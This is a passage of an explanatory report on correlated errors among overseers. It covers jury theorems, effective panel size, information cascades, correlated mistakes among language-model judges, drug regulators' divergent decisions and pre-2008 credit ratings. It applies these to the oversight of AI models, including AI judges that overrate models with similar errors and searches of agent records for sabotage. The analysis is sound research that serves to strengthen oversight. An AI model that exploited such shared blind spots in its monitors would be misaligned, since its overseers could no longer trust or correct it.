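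Dietrich and Spiekermann revised Condorcet's theorem to allow for influences that judges share. They assume that votes are independent only once those influences are held fixed, and that judges do well more often than badly. For example, cases in which each judge has a 60% chance of being right must be at least as common as cases in which the chance is 40%. Larger groups are still more likely to be right than smaller ones, but even a huge group can be wrong.

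In the table's last column, the evidence is sound in 90% of cases, and each judge is then right 87.5% of the time. In the other 10% it is misleading, and each judge is right only 12.5% of the time. Each judge is still right 80% of the time overall.

| Number of judges | Majority correct, independent errors | Majority correct, evidence sometimes misleading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.6% |
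| 5 | 94.2% | 88.7% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 89.8% |
| Very many | Nearly 100% | 90% |

Going from five judges to nine adds about one percentage point of accuracy, while halving the share of cases with misleading evidence would raise the ceiling from 90% to 95%. Cases with misleading evidence are the jury equivalent of Eckhardt and Lee's hard cases. In the hospital example, the misleading evidence is the wrong model version.

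According to *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017), Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that Condorcet's result can survive some dependence between votes. Very large groups still become almost certain to be right if the average covariance between votes, a measure of how much they vary together, is small enough. Pivato extends this to societies in which people influence one another through a social network, provided the network is not too densely connected. A group whose members all read the same file doesn't meet the condition, because each new member is as closely tied to the others as the existing members are.

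Results about very large groups also have little bearing on AI oversight, where perhaps one or two bodies look for some dangers. Kaniovski (2008) found that when votes are positively correlated, adding members to a small jury can make it less accurate until it reaches a certain size, after which more members help.

### How many independent judges is a panel worth?

Survey statisticians have a formula for this, since asking ten members of one family how they will vote reveals less than asking ten strangers. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence*, apply it to auditors of AI systems. Suppose n auditors each miss a fault with probability p, and the correlation between any two auditors' misses is ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. The share of auditors who miss a fault varies from one fault to the next. Its variance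 is

p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For independent auditors, the variance would be just p(1 − p)/n. The effective number of auditors is the number of independent ones that would give the same variance as the correlated group:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten overseers with a correlation of ρ = 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones. As the group grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation no group is worth more than two independent overseers.

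The formula assumes that all the overseers have the same miss rate and that every pair is equally correlated. It also measures how much the average verdict varies, which is different from the chance that every overseer misses the same danger. In the hospital example with a shared cause, the correlation between any two overseers' misses is about 0.18, which makes the four worth about 2.6 independent ones. Putting 2.6 into the product rule predicts that all of them would miss about one dangerous model in 380, but the true figure was one in 50. Kaniovski similarly argues that jurors' competence and the correlation between their votes determine only a range for a jury's accuracy. The effective number is a useful reminder that correlated overseers are worth fewer than their count, but it is a poor way to estimate the risk of a catastrophe.

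### Copying the first verdict

Errors can become much more correlated when overseers see one another's verdicts. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) analyses this effect as an information cascade, in which people who decide one after another copy earlier verdicts and stop adding what they know themselves.

Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Each overseer runs a private test that gives the right answer 70% of the time. Overseers can see earlier verdicts but not the test results behind them. Each announces the answer that seems more likely, or tosses a coin if the evidence is balanced.

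1. The first overseer has only her own test, so she announces its result. Say it is "safe".
2. The second overseer can work out what the first one's test showed. If his own test also says "safe", he agrees. If it says "dangerous", the two tests cancel out and he tosses a coin.
3. If the first two verdicts differ, they cancel out and the third overseer is in the same position as the first. If both were "safe", she announces "safe" even if her own test says "dangerous". Her test cancels the first verdict, and the second verdict still points slightly towards "safe", although it may have come from a coin toss.
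4. The fourth overseer knows that the third would have said "safe" whatever her test showed. He learns nothing from her verdict, so he faces the same choice as she did and also says "safe". So does everyone after him.

The first two verdicts are both wrong with probability 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.35), or 19.5%, and both right with probability 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.15), or 59.5%. If they disagree, the process starts again. About 25% of cascades therefore settle on the wrong answer (19.5 out of every 79). A single overseer would be wrong 30% of the time, so a line of a hundred does only slightly better than one. If 21 overseers had pooled their tests and followed the majority, they would have been right 97% of the time.

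People form cascades in the laboratory, though less readily than the theory predicts. In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997), Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt had students take turns guessing which of two urns was in use. Each student privately saw one ball drawn from the urn and heard the earlier guesses. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the earlier guesses made one possible. Georg Weizsäcker pooled 13 such experiments in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (2010) and found that people trusted their own information too much. On average, they went against it only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded two to one. This excess trust costs them some winnings but gives those who come later more to learn from.

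Overseers who publish in sequence could start a cascade, particularly since the first verdict on a new model usually comes from its developer, which has an interest in a favourable one. But two features of AI oversight make a false all-clear less likely than in the example. One is that the two kinds of error aren't equally harmful. After two "safe" verdicts, a third overseer whose own test says "dangerous" should still put the chance that the model is dangerous at 43%. She would clear it only if she thought releasing a dangerous model was about as bad as delaying a safe one. If she objects instead, later overseers may copy her objection, so a cascade can also spread a false alarm.

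The other feature is that overseers often publish some of their evidence. A cascade may rest on only two verdicts, however many overseers have joined it. One published "dangerous" test result, together with a later overseer's own "dangerous" result, would outweigh those two verdicts.

### Share the evidence before the verdicts

Discussion makes judges' votes less independent, but it can also correct misunderstandings and spread useful evidence. For this reason, Dietrich and Spiekermann reject the idea that judges shouldn't talk to one another, which Condorcet's theorem seems to imply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes ideal deliberation as everyone sharing their sources. This sharing makes the judges more alike, but it bases each one's judgment on a wider range of sources.

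Suppose three overseers each have a private test that is right 70% of the time. If they share their results and each follows the majority, each overseer's accuracy rises to 78.4%. But their verdicts are now always identical, so the second and third add nothing to the first. A minister who treated the verdicts as independent would think the majority was right 88% of the time, rather than 78.4%.

If any one overseer can block a release, sharing evidence could cause them to miss more dangerous models. Before sharing, all three tests miss a dangerous model 2.7% of the time. If the overseers share their results and all follow the majority, they miss it 21.6% of the time. They can avoid this by agreeing to object whenever any one test points to danger.

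Sharing verdicts early is worse, because it can permanently hide evidence. In the cascade, the third overseer's "dangerous" result never becomes public, so later overseers can't take it into account. Overseers can get most of the benefit of both independence and discussion if they each record a verdict before seeing the others' and then exchange test results. The exchange can't correct a fault in evidence that they all received from the same developer.

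### AI models as judges

Overseers now delegate some of their analysis to AI models. METR, for example, has used AI agents. A model that grades other models' output is often called a judge. Judges from different companies make many of the same mistakes, so using several of them doesn't provide fully independent opinions.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. In one set of results, covering 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Random choice is an easy baseline to exceed, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would probably cluster on them too. But more accurate models had more errors in common, even after the study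 adjusted for a shared developer. Models used as graders also tended to overrate models weaker than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given the same one.

This bias isn't limited to models from the same company. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy would predict. They then had nine models judge other models' free-text answers. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even among models of similar accuracy. One judge from Alibaba's Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model from Meta 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test.

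In a separate comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. This is worrying for oversight, because people will probably rely more on AI judges as models' mistakes become harder to spot. The researchers caution that they have shown only a correlation, and that they measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions.

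*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families to make judgments such as whether one sentence followed from another. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority view of 100 people. On the main dataset of 1,000 items, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the effective-number formula the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error patterns would have reached about 94%.

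Choosing judges from different companies did not solve the problem. The most correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60. By the formula, those two judges together are equivalent to 1.25 independent ones. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated.

Some of Kohli's "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since at least 80% of the people agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 items. But even on those clear items, the nine judges were worth only about 2.7 independent judges. On a different task, choosing the better of two answers, the right choice was less open to dispute, and the nine were worth about two. Newer models have since replaced these, and correlations among the newer ones could be higher or lower.

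Panels can still be worth using. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling products for online shops, 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. Kohli found a much smaller gap, and in both studies most of the correlation remained when the judges came from different families.

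AI judges have other shared faults that a larger panel may not remove. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), models from four families chose between pairs of answers. Each family favoured its own members by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. The judges also reversed their choice in 55.4% of cases when the same two answers appeared in the opposite order. Comparing verdicts after swapping the order would expose that fault, but adding judges who share it might not.

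Gradient Institute, an Australian research group, warns in *Scaling Sameness* (2026) that a shared failure can look exactly like successful corroboration. It suggests treating unanimous agreement between AI systems in ambiguous or novel situations as a possible warning sign. Kohli's results support a milder conclusion. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% when at least one dissented. Agreement was therefore a good sign, but unanimous verdicts were still wrong about one time in eleven. Independent judges would have been unanimously wrong about one time in 5,000.

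Searching an agent's records for signs of sabotage differs from comparing sentences or labelling products, so these figures don't apply directly to AI oversight. An institute could measure the correlation between its own judges' errors by planting known problems in test records and checking which ones each judge missed. It could include human reviewers in the test. Kohli estimates that ten people were equivalent to between four and six independent judges on the sentence tasks, about twice the estimate for the nine models.

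## Drug reviews that stopped what other regulators approved

A company that wants to sell a medicine in several countries usually gives every regulator much the same trial results. Misleading results have sometimes led regulators to make the same mistake. But some regulators have refused or withdrawn drugs that others allowed, and later events proved several of those decisions right. These cases are the best evidence that a second review can catch mistakes even when the company supplies the data.

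### Thalidomide

In September 1960 the American company Merrell asked the FDA for permission to sell thalidomide, a sleeping pill that had been on the market in Europe since about 1957. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had started at the agency the month before. *Autobiographical Reflections*, Kelsey's memoir, recalls that her supervisors gave it to her because they expected a sleeping pill to be easy to review. If the FDA raised no objection within 60 days, Merrell could start selling the drug.

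Three people reviewed the application, any one of whom could hold it up, and all three found gaps. The chemist, Lee Geismar, had trained in Germany and found mistakes in Merrell's translations of the German research. The pharmacologist, Jiro Oyama, questioned how well the body absorbed the drug, since it might have seemed harmless in animals only because they absorbed so little. Kelsey found that many of the roughly thirty doctors' reports were closer to testimonials than to studies. Her husband, a government pharmacologist, called one section "an interesting collection of meaningless pseudoscientific jargon", according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. Warsh (2018) points out that the popular story of one woman against a drug company often leaves out the rest of the team.

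Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about nerve damage in patients who had taken thalidomide for some time. Merrell's representative, Joseph Murray, had also seen the letter but had not mentioned it in several phone calls. She had the company question the doctors who were testing the drug, and several American cases turned up. FDA staff already knew that some medicines harmed newborns and fetuses. Kelsey reasoned that if thalidomide could damage an adult's nerves within months, it might also harm a fetus exposed to it for up to nine. Merrell had studied the drug's use only in late pregnancy. The company offered to print a warning but would not run another study. In September Murray pressed for a release date in time for Christmas, and Kelsey told him again that she was worried about the "possible effect on a fetus", according to a memo in KevinMD's *How one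 woman prevented a pharmaceutical disaster* (2019).

On 30 November 1961 Murray told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide because of a possible link with birth defects. This surprised Kelsey, who had no evidence that the drug caused missing limbs. She had objected because nobody had shown that it was safe in pregnancy. The National Archives' *Thalidomide and society* estimates that more than 24,000 babies worldwide were born with disabilities because of the drug.

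The drug still harmed some babies in the United States. Merrell had given tablets to more than 1,000 doctors, though the list it first gave the FDA had only thirty or forty names. The FDA later linked ten cases of limb defects to those tablets and at least seven to tablets from abroad.

Thalidomide is weaker evidence for a second review than its fame suggests, because West Germany and Britain had barely done a first one. In 1957, West Germany required companies only to register a medicine, according to BfArM's *History*. A British committee did consider thalidomide in 1958, but only to classify it for price rules. The committee had the manufacturer's marketing literature, did no testing, and called thalidomide a "new drug of proved value". In March 1963, Britain's health minister was still waiting for advice on whether companies should have to submit new drugs before selling them, according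 to Hansard (1963). Kelsey's team did resist the drug's reputation. Kelsey suspected that Merrell's application was so poor because approval seemed certain for a drug that sold well in Europe.

The American refusal could also have helped German doctors find the cause sooner. H. Weicker, who was investigating the limb defects in Germany, asked medical centres in the United States whether they had seen an increase. Only one had, in Merrell's home city of Cincinnati. Weicker had been led to believe that thalidomide was on sale across the country, so he ruled it out as the cause. Landau valued parallel policies because they allow comparisons, but a comparison can mislead people who don't know which policy each country followed.

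### Later catches

In more recent cases, both European and American regulators had reviewed the drug. The European Union approved rimonabant, a weight-loss drug, in June 2006. A year later an FDA advisory panel voted 14–0 against it, and its maker, Sanofi-Aventis, withdrew the American application. Both regulators had the company's trials, but the FDA had also asked outside specialists to re-examine the individual reports of possible suicidal thoughts and behaviour. These turned out to be about twice as common on the drug as on a placebo. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses new drugs for the EU, had thought that warnings could manage the risk of depression. In October 2008 it recommended suspending sales.

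Benfluorex stayed on sale in France long after it had left other markets. Servier sold it from 1976 for overweight people with diabetes, and many others took it to lose weight. The body turns both benfluorex and fenfluramine, a diet drug that manufacturers withdrew in 1997, into the same substance, which can damage heart valves. Benfluorex left the Spanish market in 2003, but France did not stop sales until November 2009, after Irène Frachon, a lung specialist, had collected cases of valve damage. Servier had given commercial reasons for leaving other markets, so French officials could easily overlook the warning in those withdrawals. Estimates of deaths in France range from about 500 to 2,000.

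Australia was the first country to withdraw lumiracoxib, an arthritis painkiller, in August 2007, after eight reports of serious liver damage, including two deaths and two liver transplants. The FDA refused to approve the drug the following month, Canada stopped sales in October, and the EMA recommended withdrawal in December. Australia's regulator acted first because it responded quickly to reports from its own patients, not because it had better trials. The other regulators then re-examined the drug.

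The FDA and the EMA applied different standards to the same evidence on aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. Biogen had stopped two nearly identical trials in 2019 because they seemed bound to fail. A later analysis found a small benefit at the high dose in one trial and none in the other. The FDA approved the drug in June 2021, against the advice of its outside experts, because it cleared the protein amyloid from the brain, which the agency thought was reasonably likely to help patients. In December the EMA's committee decided against the drug. It said that nobody had established a link between clearing amyloid and improving symptoms, and it raised concerns about swelling and bleeding in the brain. Biogen withdrew its applications in Europe and Canada the following spring (Lexchin 2023, *New drug submissions in Canada*). It is less certain that the EMA caught a mistake here than with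 rimonabant, because no later trial settled whether aducanumab works.

### A drug that nearly everyone cleared

The FDA approved the painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, in May 1999, and it was eventually sold in more than 80 countries. In a large trial that Merck published in 2000, about 0.4% of patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protects the heart. The FDA added a warning to the label in 2002 but left the drug on the market. In September 2004 another Merck trial found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes on rofecoxib as on a placebo, and Merck itself withdrew the drug worldwide.

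Regulators had relied on the same company trials, mostly too short or too small to reveal the danger, and had no large placebo trial that could test Merck's explanation. Missing limbs are so rare that a cluster stands out, but heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so a doctor who saw one had little reason to suspect the painkiller. Rofecoxib was thus one of Eckhardt and Lee's hard cases. The new trial exposed the risk, whereas another review of the same file would probably have added little.

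### How often the FDA and the EMA agree

*A Comparison of EMA and FDA Decisions for New Drug Marketing Applications* (Kashoki, Hanaizi and colleagues, 2019) examined 107 applications that both agencies decided between 2014 and 2016. The agencies' first decisions agreed 91% of the time. In eight cases the EMA approved a drug that the FDA initially turned down, and in one case the reverse happened, according to *EMA and FDA Historically Agree on Just About Every New Drug Approval* (Brennan, 2019). After companies resubmitted applications or asked for reconsideration, agreement rose to 98%. The agencies disagreed most often because they reached different conclusions about whether the drug worked, and next most often because they had received different clinical data.

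Regulators approve most of the applications they decide, so two agencies would often agree by chance, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that both are usually right. Health Canada, for example, approved 257 of the 272 new drugs it considered between December 2015 and the end of 2022, or 94%, by Lexchin's count. Two agencies that each approved 94% of applications at random would agree on about 90% of them.

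Agreement is much lower where refusals are common. *Considering Global Development* compares 176 requests that companies made to both agencies for special support in developing promising drugs. The agencies gave the same answer to 63.6% of them, granting 55 and denying 57. At those rates, chance alone would produce agreement of up to about 50%.

Agreement beyond chance could mean that both agencies are accurate or that they make the same errors. Kashoki and colleagues found that the two agencies had raised remarkably similar questions about the same applications. The EMA attributes the high agreement partly to closer cooperation since 2003, but says each agency evaluates applications independently. Both claims can be true, but the agencies also jointly advise companies on trial design, so a weakness in that advice could affect the evidence before either review begins.

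Later results can help show which agency was right, and in one of the two final disagreements in the sample they make the FDA's doubts look justified. The drug was ataluren, a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. The EU approved it in 2014, partly because patients had few treatments, on condition that the company ran more trials. FDA officials refused to accept it because the studies of its effectiveness were "negative or problematic", according to Citeline's *How Accelerated Approval Works*. Two further trials missed their goals, and in September 2023 the EMA's committee turned against the drug, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *PTC Therapeutics’ Translarna misses European regulatory hurdle again* (2024).

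The FDA was not always stricter than the EMA. In 2018 the EMA's committee refused another Duchenne drug, eteplirsen, which the FDA had approved, and in the same week backed wider use of ataluren (Sheridan, 2018, *EMA expands Translarna DMD label while nixing Exondys application*).

Lau and Seifert (2025) counted approvals rather than decisions in *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*. Between 2013 and 2023, both agencies approved 347 of the same new drugs, the FDA alone approved 185, and the EMA alone approved 42. Most of the 227 drugs approved by only one agency are probably not disagreements. A company may never have applied to the other agency, and 43 of the FDA's 185 were approved in 2023, so some may still have been waiting for a European decision.

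### Why regulators reach different verdicts

*Considering Global Development* examined 58 split decisions, and the agencies had received different data in only seven of them. The agencies' policies differed in 13 cases, and patients in one region had other treatments available in four.

Regulators also differ in how they examine a company's data. FDA reviewers routinely receive patient-level records and run their own analyses. The EMA has mostly worked from the company's analyses and began a pilot project with raw data only in 2022. The records matter because the way a company classifies a patient's symptoms can hide a pattern, as the rimonabant case shows. An AI evaluator could similarly ask for a developer's full test logs instead of a summary. Kelsey's team took the simpler step of asking for evidence that the company had not produced.

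Before a drug is approved, the company has to show that it is safe, so an unanswered question is reason enough to wait. Once the drug is on sale, a regulator usually needs evidence of harm before it can act. This favored benfluorex, which was already on the French market. Kelsey remarked that withdrawing an approval was tedious, so reviewers did well to settle every known problem beforehand.

Two agencies can also appear to disagree because one decided later, with more data. Kashoki and colleagues found that most drugs the FDA approved at the second attempt were approved with extra data that the EMA had already received during its first review. *FDA first to global follow-on* (Kim, Urushihara and colleagues, 2026) studied cancer drugs that the FDA approved first. The EMA later approved 28 of them, relying on the same main trials for 24. For 21 of those 24, it used a different cut-off date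 for the data, usually a later one. The later dates gave it longer follow-up of the same patients, but not an independent trial.

### Refusals that may have been mistakes

President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in 1962. Regulators rarely receive such recognition for approving a useful drug on time, and the patients harmed by a needless refusal are hard to identify, but delays can be measured. *FDA and EMA Approvals of New Breast Cancer Drugs* found that the FDA had acted first on 15 of 17 drugs, with a median gap of 363 days across all 17. That figure does not show how many European patients would have lived longer with earlier access, or how many the delay protected from a drug that did not help.

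Some refusals do look doubtful in hindsight. A study of 912 FDA applications found 22 that needed another round of review mainly because of doubts about effectiveness. The FDA eventually approved seven of these without new evidence, after reinterpreting the existing evidence, according to Endpoints News' *When efficacy is borderline FDA needs to get more consistent*. If one agency can change its mind about the same evidence, some disagreements between two agencies must also result from close judgments.

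It is hard to tell whether a regulator was right to turn down a drug that others approved. Lexchin identified 15 drugs whose Canadian applications were either withdrawn by the company or rejected by Health Canada. The FDA approved seven of them and the EMA six, with some overlap. Two, lorcaserin and panobinostat, left the American market 32 and 71 months after their makers stopped seeking approval in Canada. Lexchin attributes both exits to safety, although panobinostat's maker gave up its American approval because it could not complete the follow-up trials that the FDA required. Health Canada published few details of its objections, so its caution may have been foresight or luck. It later approved another of the 15, the kidney drug finerenone, after a second application.

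### When one regulator relies on another

Many regulators now use a foreign agency's assessment instead of repeating all of it, a practice called reliance. Most countries lack the staff to assess every new medicine in full, and patients wait while several agencies repeat the same work. The World Health Organization encouraged reliance in guidance published in 2021, under which each regulator still makes its own decision and remains responsible for it. Wealthy countries rely on others too, and since January 2024 Britain has offered a faster route for drugs that certain foreign regulators have already approved.

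Australia has a similar arrangement. Kim and colleagues found that five of the 18 Australian cancer-drug approvals they analysed matched the FDA's on every feature they compared, consistent with direct reliance on the American review. These five reviews were no quicker than the others, taking a median of 394 days against 382. Companies had typically applied in Australia about a year after applying in the United States, perhaps to wait for the FDA's decision.

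Suppose ten countries each miss one harmful drug in ten. If they review drugs separately and their failures are independent, each harmful drug reaches one market on average, and patients in the other nine provide a comparison. If nine countries copy the tenth, the average stays the same, but nine in ten harmful drugs reach no market and the other reaches all ten. An investigator like Weicker could then not compare countries that had the drug with countries that didn't.

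Reliance may still be the right choice for a small regulator. If it would miss three in ten harmful drugs on its own, copying a regulator that misses one in ten protects its patients better. It could also use the time saved to do something the other regulator did not, such as watching for side effects after the drug goes on sale.

Japan's regulator used the same main trials as the FDA for 11 of the 15 cancer drugs it approved, but for eight of them it analyzed a different group of patients because it looked specifically at results from Japan. Most of these trials had fewer than 200 patients, so a separate analysis might reveal a large difference in how well a drug worked but would probably miss a rare side effect.

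## Credit ratings and risk models shared by supervisors before 2008

Unlike drug regulators that rely on a foreign public agency, many financial regulators before 2008 relied on three private companies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, even though the sellers of securities paid these companies for their ratings. When the three misjudged securities made from American mortgages, the supervisors of banks, brokers and insurers all made the same mistake.

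A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to default, or of how much a lender should expect to lose. The top rating is triple-A, and anything below the triple-B range is called "junk". *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) cites Fitch's estimates that about 0.2% of triple-A corporate bonds default within ten years, compared with 7.3% of those rated just above junk.

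### How ratings entered the rules

American bank regulators began using ratings in the 1930s, and in 1936 they barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let brokers hold less capital against highly rated bonds. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs a firm's losses before its customers or lenders suffer. State insurance regulators also tied insurers' required capital to the riskiness of their bonds, and by the mid-2000s they took most of their risk classes directly from the rating agencies.

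Regulators relied on credit ratings because they lacked the staff to analyse thousands of bonds, the agencies had a long record with corporate debt, and a bank could manipulate its own opinion of a bond more easily than a published rating. But the rules also rewarded banks for buying highly rated securities. From 2002, an American bank needed $4 of capital for every $100 of ordinary home loans it held, but only $1.60 for every $100 of triple-A mortgage securities. It could cut the capital it needed by more than half by swapping its loans for triple-A securities made from similar loans.

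The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors from the main financial centres, extended the approach in its 2004 accord, Basel II. Under the simpler option, the capital a bank had to hold depended on outside ratings. Large banks could instead use their own models to estimate each borrower's chance of default, then enter the results into a formula that all such banks shared. Since 1996 the committee had also let banks use "value at risk" models for their trading. These models estimate the loss that a bank should exceed in only one ten-day period in a hundred. Supervisors had to approve the models, but the banks built and ran them.

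Basel II came too late to explain the mortgage boom. European banks adopted it in 2007 and 2008, and American commercial banks had not yet adopted it when the crisis began. It did affect Northern Rock, however. In June 2007 the FSA, Britain's financial supervisor, allowed the bank to use its own models, which reduced the capital it needed. The bank announced a 30% increase in its dividend the next month and needed emergency support in September.

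### Two bonds and two overseers

To make a mortgage security, a bank pools many loans and sells slices of the income. Junior slices take the first losses, and the senior slice loses money only when the junior ones are worthless. Coval and colleagues illustrate this with a pool of two bonds, each with a 10% chance of default. The junior slice fails if either bond defaults, and the senior slice fails only if both do.

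If the defaults are independent, the senior claim fails with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If the bonds always default together, it fails 10% of the time, and pooling has achieved nothing. For two bonds that each default with probability p, and whose defaults have a correlation of ρ, the probability that both default is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

A correlation of 0.2 between the bonds' defaults raises the senior claim's risk from 1% to 2.8%. An analyst who knew each bond's risk exactly but misjudged the correlation could still be wrong about the senior claim's risk by a factor of ten. The same formula applies to two overseers who each miss one dangerous model in ten.

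The three rating agencies had built their expertise on rating single companies, which did not require knowing how often defaults coincide. They had to estimate this to rate pools of loans, but the data on subprime mortgages, which go to riskier borrowers, covered only a few good years. All three also used versions of the same statistical model, so a second triple-A rating was weaker evidence of safety than it appeared.

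Banks then repackaged the riskier slices from many pools into new pools, called collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), and sliced those too. In the two-bond example, the junior claim fails 19% of the time. If a bank combines it with an identical claim from another pool, the new senior claim fails 3.6% of the time if the four bonds default independently, but 10% of the time if they all default together.

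Coval and colleagues also simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds, each bond with a 5% chance of defaulting within five years. Doubling that chance to 10% reduced the expected payment on the original senior slices by only 0.01%, but it halved the expected payment on one slice of the repackaged pool that had started as triple-A. The original senior slices were also rated triple-A, so securities with the same rating differed greatly in how much a small error about the bonds affected them.

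### What happened to the triple-A securities

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created, reported in 2011 that Moody's had rated nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities triple-A between 2000 and 2007. According to the commission chair's opening remarks in HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*, Moody's gave that rating to 9,029 mortgage-related securities worth $869 billion in 2006 alone, and later downgraded 83%. When he spoke, only four American corporations had a triple-A rating from Moody's.

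A second rating agency did not necessarily catch the first one's mistake. In August 2006 Moody's and S&P both gave triple-A ratings to the safest slice of a $338 million pool of subprime second mortgages that Goldman Sachs had put together, as The New York Times (2008) reported. Eight months later Moody's warned that it might downgrade the slice, and by the end of 2007 it had cut its rating to junk.

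A downgraded security does not necessarily lose money, however. Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig found in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (2018) that triple-A mortgage securities had lost only 2.3% on average by the end of 2013. Larry Cordell and colleagues estimated in *Collateral Damage* (2011) that CDOs built from such securities would eventually lose 65% of their original value. The simulation showed roughly the same pattern. The figure of 83% therefore exaggerates how badly the agencies misjudged ordinary mortgage securities, but their ratings of CDOs were disastrous.

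### Warnings that everyone would sell at once

Shared models can also do damage by making firms act alike, as the economist Avinash Persaud described in *Sending the Herd off the Cliff Edge* (2000). Suppose many banks limit their risk with similar models. When prices fall, the models' risk estimates rise, and each bank sells some of its holdings to get back under its limit. The sales push prices down further, which raises the estimates and makes the banks sell again. One bank could sell without much trouble, but when all of them try, there are few buyers left.

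*An Academic Response to Basel II* (Jón Daníelsson and colleagues, 2001) raised a similar objection to the draft rules. It warned that they would make crises more likely and criticised their heavy reliance on rating agencies, which nobody regulated and whose forecasts were inconsistent.

Even an accurate model can set off a wave of selling if enough banks use it, so this danger differs from that of the misjudged CDOs. In the crisis, the misjudged ratings led to a wave of selling. A Senate inquiry concluded that the agencies' mass downgrades had "precipitated the collapse" of the markets for mortgage securities and CDOs, according to HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a ‘key cause’ of the financial crisis*. The agencies were correcting their mistake, but everyone who had relied on the old ratings had to react at the same time.

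After the crisis, the FSA's chair, Adair Turner, reached much the same view as the earlier critics. His report, *The Turner Review* (2009), has a section on "misplaced reliance on sophisticated maths". Value-at-risk models treat each firm's trades as independent of other firms' trades and too small to move the market. Turner argued that if many firms react alike, the models may show low and falling risk just when the danger to the whole system is greatest.

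In a statement in The Global Treasurer's *The FSA Publishes 'The Turner Review'* (2009), Turner also blamed a belief behind the models, the "theory of rational and self-correcting markets". Supervisors who trusted markets to price risk correctly had little reason to check the ratings. If that belief was the main cause, different models would have helped less than different supervisors. InsureReinsure reported that Turner considered the failure to look at the "big picture" far more important than failures in supervising particular firms.

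### Rival explanations

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission gave other causes more weight than shared ratings and models. It called the rating agencies essential to the disaster, but it attributed the crisis to human action and inaction rather than to "computer models gone haywire". It rejected the claim that regulators had lacked power, since the SEC could have made investment banks hold more capital and the Federal Reserve could have set stricter standards for mortgage lending. The commission found that regulators often lacked the political will to act, and that the financial industry had spent heavily on lobbying and campaign contributions.

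American politics helps explain why so many bad loans were made, but it explains less about who bought them. IKB, a German bank that mostly lent to medium-sized companies, needed a rescue in July 2007 because a fund it backed had bought highly rated securities tied to American mortgages. Its supervisors had a different legal mandate from their American counterparts and answered to a different government, but they used the same ratings and shared some of the same optimism.

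There is good evidence that the agencies' business model made the ratings too generous. Carl Levin, who chaired the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, said that the agencies had let Wall Street influence their analysis and "did it for the money". The agencies' combined annual revenues doubled to over $6 billion between 2002 and 2007. Federal investigators found a message in which an analyst wrote that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) studied 916 CDOs and found that a leading agency often made the triple-A slice larger than its own model implied. The CDOs with the largest adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades, a pattern that an honest modelling error would not produce.

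In *Testimony of Raymond W. McDaniel*, Moody's chief executive blamed economic conditions that were "unprecedented and unanticipated". He said that the 2006 loans had at first performed much like earlier subprime loans, and that it wasn't clear they would do worse until data from the second quarter of 2007 arrived. This may fairly describe what the agency believed about the loans, but it doesn't explain the adjustments that Griffin and Tang found.

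Several issuers kept a great many of their own securities, which suggests that they had not simply bought ratings they knew to be false. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that companies that arranged and insured CDOs had believed their own models and kept much of the risk. Citigroup's chief executive told the commission that a $40 billion position in highly rated mortgage securities would not have attracted his attention. Traders might have gambled with their employers' money, but *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng and colleagues, 2014) examined how mid-level managers who worked with mortgage securities bought and sold their own homes. On average, the managers did not sell or become more cautious before the crash, so most of them probably didn't see it coming.

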